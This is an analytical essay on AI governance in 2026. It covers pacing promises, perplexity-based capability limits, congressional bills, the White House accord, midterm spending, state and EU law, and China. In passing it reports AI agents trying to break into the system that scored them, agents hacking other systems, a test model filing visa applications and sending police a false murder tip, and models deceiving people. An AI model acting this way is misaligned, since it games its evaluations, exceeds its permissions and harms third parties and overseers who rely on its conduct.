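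However, OpenAI was selling GPT-6.2 Astra by November, and Google released its four models in the seven weeks to 18 November. One of them, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored nine points higher than its predecessor on the index run by Artificial Analysis, an independent model tester. Google at first opened that model only to selected users, a precaution that limits who uses a model but does not slow its development. Google broke no promise, because Hassabis had endorsed the direction of Amodei's essay but not any particular speed.

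The promises were so vague that it is hard to judge whether anyone kept them. Altman said progress would remain rapid but should be "slower than it otherwise could be". To test that, an outsider would have to know how fast OpenAI would have gone if Amodei had never written his essay. Release dates are a poor guide, since a company can release many small improvements while holding back a large one, or the reverse.

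In a filing on 2 November, Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Its revenue for the quarter was $17 billion. If revenue stayed at that level, Anthropic would need about 13 years to take in $895 billion, before paying any other bills. If revenue kept growing by 47 per cent a quarter, as it just had, Anthropic would take in that much within two years. Anthropic can afford the commitments only if it continues to grow very quickly, and it was making them while its head argued for a slower pace.

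### Limits on capability

On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, tried to make pacing more precise by proposing that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, but companies could pass each one only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

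They suggested perplexity as a yardstick, an idea that came from Pachocki. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a better model has a lower score. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 to the two words that actually come next in a document. The product is 1/16, the same as if it had given each word a probability of 1/4, so its perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as someone guessing among four equally likely words.

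Perplexity has an advantage over the number of calculations used in training, which was the measure in President Biden's 2023 order. A better training method can produce a more capable model from the same number of calculations, and a limit on calculations would miss that improvement. But a company knows the number of calculations in advance, whereas it has to train a model at least partly to learn its perplexity.

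Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also argued that using it would push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. A company could make a model much better at finding weaknesses in software this way, for example, without making it any better at predicting text, which is what perplexity measures.

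Something similar happened after 1963, when governments barred from testing nuclear bombs in the atmosphere tested more of them underground. The substitute might be riskier here, because reinforcement learning rewards high scores, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident had tried to break into the system that scored them. A limit on several measures at once would be harder to get around but would give the companies more to argue about. By 5 December they had published figures and proposals but had not agreed on a limit.

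### Momentum and competition

The events of 2026 look at first like technological momentum. Three rival company heads joined Amodei in calling for a slower pace, and most of the public wanted one, but companies kept releasing new models. Axios had described data centre construction as the most expensive infrastructure bet in history and estimated that roughly 40 per cent of the stock market was tied to expectations about AI. A sharp slowdown would hurt millions of people who have never used a chatbot, because their pensions depend on the stock market.

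Yet data centres can earn money by running models that already exist. Their owners need to keep them busy, like the power station managers Thomas Hughes described, but don't need a cleverer model every month to do so. Zuckerberg made a related point when he urged companies to put most of their computing power into serving people instead of racing towards recursive self-improvement. The money already spent on data centres therefore explains why AI is unlikely to become less common, but not why companies must keep making it more capable.

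Competition explains that better. Anthropic would lose customers if it stopped improving its models while Google carried on. If both stopped, those customers would have nowhere better to go. The companies could slow down together and lose far less business than any of them would alone, provided that each could check on the others and China did not catch up. Those conditions would be hard to meet, but an agreement could end the race, whereas it could not end a suburb's dependence on cars.

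The distinction is becoming less clear as spending grows. Anthropic's $895 billion of commitments make sense only if it sells far more than it does now, which may not be possible with today's models. Even if every rival agreed to slow down, Anthropic would still have to pay those bills. In 2026, AI companies could still withhold a model that failed its tests and put off training another, but they did not gain control of the whole industry's pace. Each new spending commitment makes slowing down more expensive for them.

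## From public worry to government action, 2026

In the autumn of 2026, 77 per cent of Americans wanted AI companies to slow down or stop, but the companies could not easily do so together without governments' help. By early December Congress had passed none of the bills that would have regulated the most capable models. Public worry still affected what politicians did that autumn, mostly without leading directly to new laws.

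### How worry reaches lawmakers

An American drug law of 1962 shows how a scare can produce a law that has little to do with it. Senator Estes Kefauver had held hearings on the drug industry since 1959, mainly about high prices, but his bill had stalled. In July 1962 Americans read that a sedative called thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, most of them in Europe, and that a sceptical official named Frances Kelsey had kept it off the American market. Congress passed the bill unanimously that autumn. By then it did little about prices. Its main new rule required companies to prove that a drug works, although the alarm over thalidomide had been about its safety.

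In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon explained that such episodes occur when people have noticed a problem, somebody has already drafted a proposal, and politicians have a reason to act, all at the same time. A disaster can briefly bring these conditions together, creating what Kingdon called a policy window. The disaster puts the problem on the agenda, but people with a draft ready have a large say in what the law contains.

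Public attention affects who wins the argument over the draft. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Pepper Culpepper compared the rules on company takeovers in several rich countries and found that business usually got its way when few voters were paying attention. Officials relied on companies' expertise, and no politician could gain votes by opposing them. Companies lose much of this advantage once many voters start paying attention. Warnings from insiders can also reach officials without involving the public, as the laboratory study of Agent Orange did in 1969.

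### How far opinion moves policy

In *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (1983), Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro examined 357 shifts in American opinion between 1935 and 1979. When policy also changed, it moved in the same direction as opinion about two-thirds of the time, compared with half the time expected by chance. When opinion had shifted by 20 points or more, policy moved in the same direction about nine-tenths of the time. Some of this agreement may occur because politicians persuade the public, or because the same events influence both.

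Martin Gilens and Page were more pessimistic in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), which covered 1,779 proposed policy changes between 1981 and 2002. They found that average citizens' views made almost no difference after accounting for those of affluent people and organised interest groups. Even when 80 per cent of the public favoured a change, the government made it only about 43 per cent of the time. Critics replied in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) that majorities of middle-income and affluent Americans agreed on about 90 per cent of the proposals. On the rest, the affluent won only slightly more than half the time. Average citizens therefore often get what they want, though perhaps only because richer people want it too.

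On this record, compulsory safety standards had less than an even chance of becoming law within a few years, even with 86 per cent support in September 2026, so their failure to pass within ten weeks is not surprising.

Public worry is also a poor explanation for when governments acted. Pew found the same share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in June 2026 as in August 2023, but politicians' behaviour changed a great deal in the autumn of 2026. AI may have been on people's minds more by then, which Pew's question would not measure, but the incidents and the warnings from company heads were new.

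### Congress before the midterms

On 14 September, two days after Dario Amodei called for a slower pace, the House of Representatives was about to leave Washington until after the November elections. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reports that a group of Democrats asked the Speaker, Mike Johnson, to delay the break until the House had passed AI safeguards. Johnson answered the next day that the companies could regulate themselves, and that a moratorium would end America's edge over China. President Trump called the alarm a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

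Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) describes several bills with sponsors from both parties, each of which would have put a different department in charge. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wanted the Commerce Department to oversee companies' published safety plans. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wanted the Energy Department to test advanced models. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran wanted every powerful model to have a "kill switch" and would have let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. But John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, said he did not see a solution that would reach a vote.

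The members also disagreed about state laws. The Obernolte–Trahan bill would have overridden those on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that when Obernolte and Trahan published a draft in June, a safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The bill was worse than no bill to anyone who thought its federal rules too weak, because it would also have suspended the states' rules.

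On 23 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a much stronger measure. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), their bill would ban AI that exceeds human thinking across different fields or is capable of destroying humanity. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then need the department's approval to release a model to the public.

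Warnings from elites explain the Sanders bill better than public fear does. Sanders argued that if the industry's leaders admitted they were losing control, it was irresponsible to let them continue. Amodei and his colleagues had supplied that premise two weeks earlier, but they had not drawn the same conclusion.

The ban seems to have been drafted in some haste. It also covers systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to deceive people. Companies had already reported deception by their models, so a strict regulator could read the clause as banning products on sale. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, praised Sanders and Casar for taking the danger seriously but preferred "a more measured approach".

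### The White House accord

Johnson and Trump summoned the company heads to lunch on 29 September, where the executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Trump thought the word "artificial" made the technology sound fake, so that day he ordered federal agencies to call it "super intelligence" instead. The government's term now covered both the assistant on its own website and the technology Sanders was proposing to ban.

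Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of controls and audits that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
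2. A team inside the company checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone involved in the other layers and makes sure that the company deals with any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord created no legal duties, although it says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". Trump called it "morally binding".

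Zuckerberg wrote the first draft. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that the idea came from a conversation with Johnson the week before, at a state dinner for Chinese president Xi Jinping. Zuckerberg circulated the text and Huang gathered support for it. Both men had rejected calls for a coordinated slowdown earlier that month, and none of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI. The heads of Microsoft and Amazon attended the lunch, but their companies did not sign.

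Public fear is a good explanation for the lunch. Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes the meeting as an attempt to address Americans' fears, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Zuckerberg spoke there of the need to build public confidence. The recent break-ins by AI agents probably explain the accord's wording about hacking. But fear does not explain the rest of the accord, since most of the public wanted a slower pace and compulsory standards, and it contains neither. As in 1962, the scare created an opportunity for others who already had a draft.

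Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the accord balanced regulation with room to innovate. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, doubted that self-policing deserved so much faith when models had already hacked other systems. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center said that only legal liability, regulation and a change to the race itself would reduce the risks. The companies were already doing some of what they promised.

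The signatories disagreed about what the accord meant. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it "a start", while David Sacks, still an adviser to Trump, treated it as the companies' acceptance of responsibility. If Sacks's reading prevails, the accord may have made a law less likely, because politicians can now cite it when asked what the government has done about AI.

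### Visa applications and deadlines

Ten days later the government began to signal a less voluntary approach. On 8 October Anthropic told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. Officials had not processed any of them. Philadelphia's police said that an Anthropic model had also sent them a false tip about a murder. The next day the Super Intelligence Force, the task force that Trump had set up to deal with AI, announced that companies must report such incidents immediately and repair the damage. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," its leaders said in a statement (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*).

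In this case, an incident is clearly the best explanation for the demand, which came within a day or so of Anthropic's disclosure. The government acted with similar speed in 1969, when a telephone call restricted Agent Orange. But those officials could order their own aircraft to stop spraying, whereas the task force was instructing private companies and named no penalty for ignoring its instructions.

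The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the members commissioned the president's science advisers to study the risks and did not discuss new laws or rules.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the first deadlines under the accord, which the White House published on 3 December. By 31 December each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. It has until 31 January to put minimum standards for those controls in place, and should aim to hold a board committee meeting by the same date. Each company must therefore hire its auditor a month before it must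 have any standards to audit, and it writes those standards itself. The list includes no deadline for the auditor to finish.

A promise of this kind has a little legal force. The Federal Trade Commission, whose chairman helps to lead the task force, can sue companies that deceive their customers, and breaking a public promise may count as deception. Deception is easier to prove when the promise is precise, so the dates are a small improvement on the original text.

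### Money and votes in November

Technology companies and investors spent heavily on the elections of 3 November through super PACs, political committees that may spend without limit if they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest AI group, Leading the Future, wanted light national rules and received money from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and from Brockman. Public First, which favours stronger safeguards, received money from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that by late October the AI super PACs were changing tactics in response to a backlash from both parties.

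Democrats won control of Congress. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) puts combined spending by AI and cryptocurrency super PACs at $250 million. By the morning after the vote, news organisations had called twelve of the competitive races in which these groups had spent money, and the side they backed had lost nine. They had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. AI groups lost their largest bet of the general election in South Carolina. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) quotes Public First calling the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

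If each of the twelve races had been a coin toss, a given side would have lost nine or more about 7 per cent of the time (299/4,096 ≈ 0.073). But the races were not independent. Most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs supported lost, but Republicans generally did badly that year, and the president's party nearly always loses seats in a midterm election. The super PACs may have supported candidates who were already likely to lose, rather than harmed their chances. White's figures also include cryptocurrency groups, which had their own disputes.

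The super PACs did better in safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), a fuller account published nine days later, reports that they won every race in which their candidate was already sure to win. Those wins are poor evidence that the super PACs can change elections, but the money wasn't necessarily wasted. Legislators who were never in danger may still remember who contributed, and may remember even more clearly what happened to a colleague the industry opposed.

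### Data centres and the states

*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes some Democratic victories partly to anger over AI data centres. This is plausible because a data centre can turn general unease about AI into a local dispute over land, water and electricity bills. Electricity bills are also part of the cost of living, which usually matters more to voters than technology does. A researcher could measure the effect by comparing how votes changed in places near a proposed data centre with how they changed in similar places without one.

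Opponents of data centres have an advantage over opponents of superintelligence, because a company usually needs a town or county to approve a building but can train a model without anyone's permission. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing the land for a large data centre called Project Blue. The council could refuse easily because nothing had been built and nobody in Tucson depended on the project. The developer then pursued it outside the city limits. A local refusal can more easily move a data centre than prevent it, but enough refusals would make computing power scarcer and more expensive.

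Trump has sided with the companies in these disputes. At the signing of the accord, he backed rapid construction despite local concerns and promised that the companies would benefit the places where they built, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

State legislatures have gone further than Congress. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiations that brought it closer to California's SB 53. From January 2027 it will require the largest developers to publish safety plans and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. However, *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (Lax and Phillips, 2012) found that state policy on 39 issues matched majority opinion in the state only about half the time. It matched more often on issues that drew more public attention, which suggests that the publicity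 of 2026 may help more laws pass.

### The December bills and Amodei's principles

In the first days of December, members of Congress introduced or circulated two strong new proposals, and Trahan had revised her earlier bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

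| | SAFE AI Act (draft) | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Two Democrats and a Republican | Adam Schiff, Democrat | Lori Trahan, Democrat |
| Who tests the models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Rule before release | Models must meet government standards | Each model needs approval | No binding federal safety standards |

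Under the SAFE AI Act, the government could also limit how fast a company's models become more capable and require people to oversee AI research. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the government ban fully automated AI research. Most of the measures would take effect only after 18 months, which is a long time in this industry.

Some of this resembles the outline for a law that Amodei had published in November. He proposed five principles: requirements for companies to assess risks, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of frontier AI development as a whole. Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators and said it had taken first steps towards following the other principles voluntarily.

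The overlap may mean that legislators listened to Amodei, or that both had been reading the same researchers. In either case, it complicates Dave Karpf's argument that the company leading the race should not design its rules, because Amodei had asked for limits that would bind Anthropic as well as its rivals. The SAFE AI Act would also go beyond his five principles by making developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. That could be very expensive for Anthropic, whose models take actions such as applying for visas.

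The revised bill no longer includes the clause overriding state laws, which is the clearest sign that politics had shifted since June, though it may not mean that many minds had changed. Obernolte, the Republican who had written the original bill with Trahan, did not sponsor the revised one, and Democrats knew that they would control Congress from January. They will still need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses, which would require many Republican votes.

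### The antitrust suit

If Congress doesn't act, the companies could try to agree among themselves to slow down, but they would risk lawsuits like the one chatbot subscribers filed on 18 September. Fear of AI explains that lawsuit only indirectly, because the plaintiffs were customers who objected to getting less AI.

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that restrain trade, but not separate decisions that happen to match. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that plaintiffs must allege more than parallel behaviour to get a case about such an agreement past its first stage. Four company heads endorsed the same idea within nine hours, which looks a little more coordinated than parallel behaviour. But they set no dates or limits, and their companies kept releasing models.

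The courts have also held since the 1960s that competitors may jointly ask the government for rules that would reduce competition. Amodei can therefore safely ask Congress for a speed limit. The companies would run more risk if they agreed on one themselves at the regular meetings they promised in the accord. Trump's approval might not protect them, since the Supreme Court decided in 1940 that encouragement from officials did not excuse oil companies that had fixed prices.

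### The planned European investigations

Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed break-ins by their agents, and largely the same incidents had led to a lunch in Washington.

Europe could respond differently because it already had a law. According to The Next Web, the Commission gained the power in August to inspect general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Anthropic's revenue continued for a year at its rate in the third quarter of 2026, a 3 per cent fine would be about $2 billion, compared with at most $1 million for each violation under California's SB 53. The incidents explain why the investigations began when they did, but the Commission's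 power to investigate came from a law that took years to draft, starting before most Europeans had heard of chatbots.

The law's early drafting may also have left a gap. According to The Next Web, some lawyers argue that its research exemption also exempts the testing of unreleased models. When the Commission proposed the law in 2021, a model under test could hardly harm anyone outside the laboratory, so the exemption would have seemed harmless. If the lawyers are right, the law does not cover the testing during which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

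### China's warnings and the hotline

China's leaders do not face competitive elections, but they do pay attention to public opinion. On 3 November the country's economic planning agency said it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, the Chinese news site ifeng reported. The same month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on such risks to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

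Elite warnings and reports of incidents abroad are the most likely explanations. The essay is weaker evidence that China would slow down. An official journal can publish a warning without hurting any Chinese company, and the government may have wanted to look responsible while Trump was telling the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. But American politicians who say that China will never discuss limits now have to explain why the party's own journal describes the danger in much the same terms as Amodei does.

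During Xi's visit to Washington in September, the two governments took steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Rivalry is the best explanation. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, because each feared that the other might mistake an accident for an attack. Beijing could make a similar mistake if American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company without anyone's instructions. A hotline does not require either side to inspect the other or give up any lead, which is presumably why it came before the harder agreements that Amodei wanted. It would help only if a government learned about an incident in time to call, and Anthropic took months to discover its model's visa applications.

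### Hasty rules and missing rules

Fear can produce bad laws. After a series of dog attacks in 1991, the British Parliament rushed through a Dangerous Dogs Act that banned pit bull terriers and three other types. Owners and the police then spent years arguing in court about whether particular dogs were pit bulls, and hospital admissions for dog bites later rose. The law targeted the types of dog that people had read about rather than the behaviour that made a dog dangerous. A ban on AI that can "deceive humans" could cause similar arguments.

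Fear can also help the companies that a law is supposed to restrain. Politicians who need to be seen to act quickly will take a draft law from anyone who has one, and in September 2026 Zuckerberg had one. A frightened public may not notice that the draft would require little beyond what companies were already doing.

But there is little evidence that Congress would have written better rules in calmer conditions. Kefauver's hearings ran for more than two years without producing a law, until thalidomide made the subject impossible to avoid. A draft from the calmer months of 2026 would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years, while the December proposals, which followed the incidents and the election, left stronger state laws in place. If Culpepper is right that companies have the most influence over rules when nobody else is paying attention, waiting for the public to calm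 down would give them more control over the result.

Legislators can reduce the danger of haste by preparing bills before a scare and including a date on which the rules expire unless renewed. The biologists' guidelines of 1976 worked partly because the National Institutes of Health could relax them as evidence came in. The drawback of an expiry date for AI rules is that the renewal vote might come in a quiet year, when most voters would have forgotten about it but the companies would still remember.
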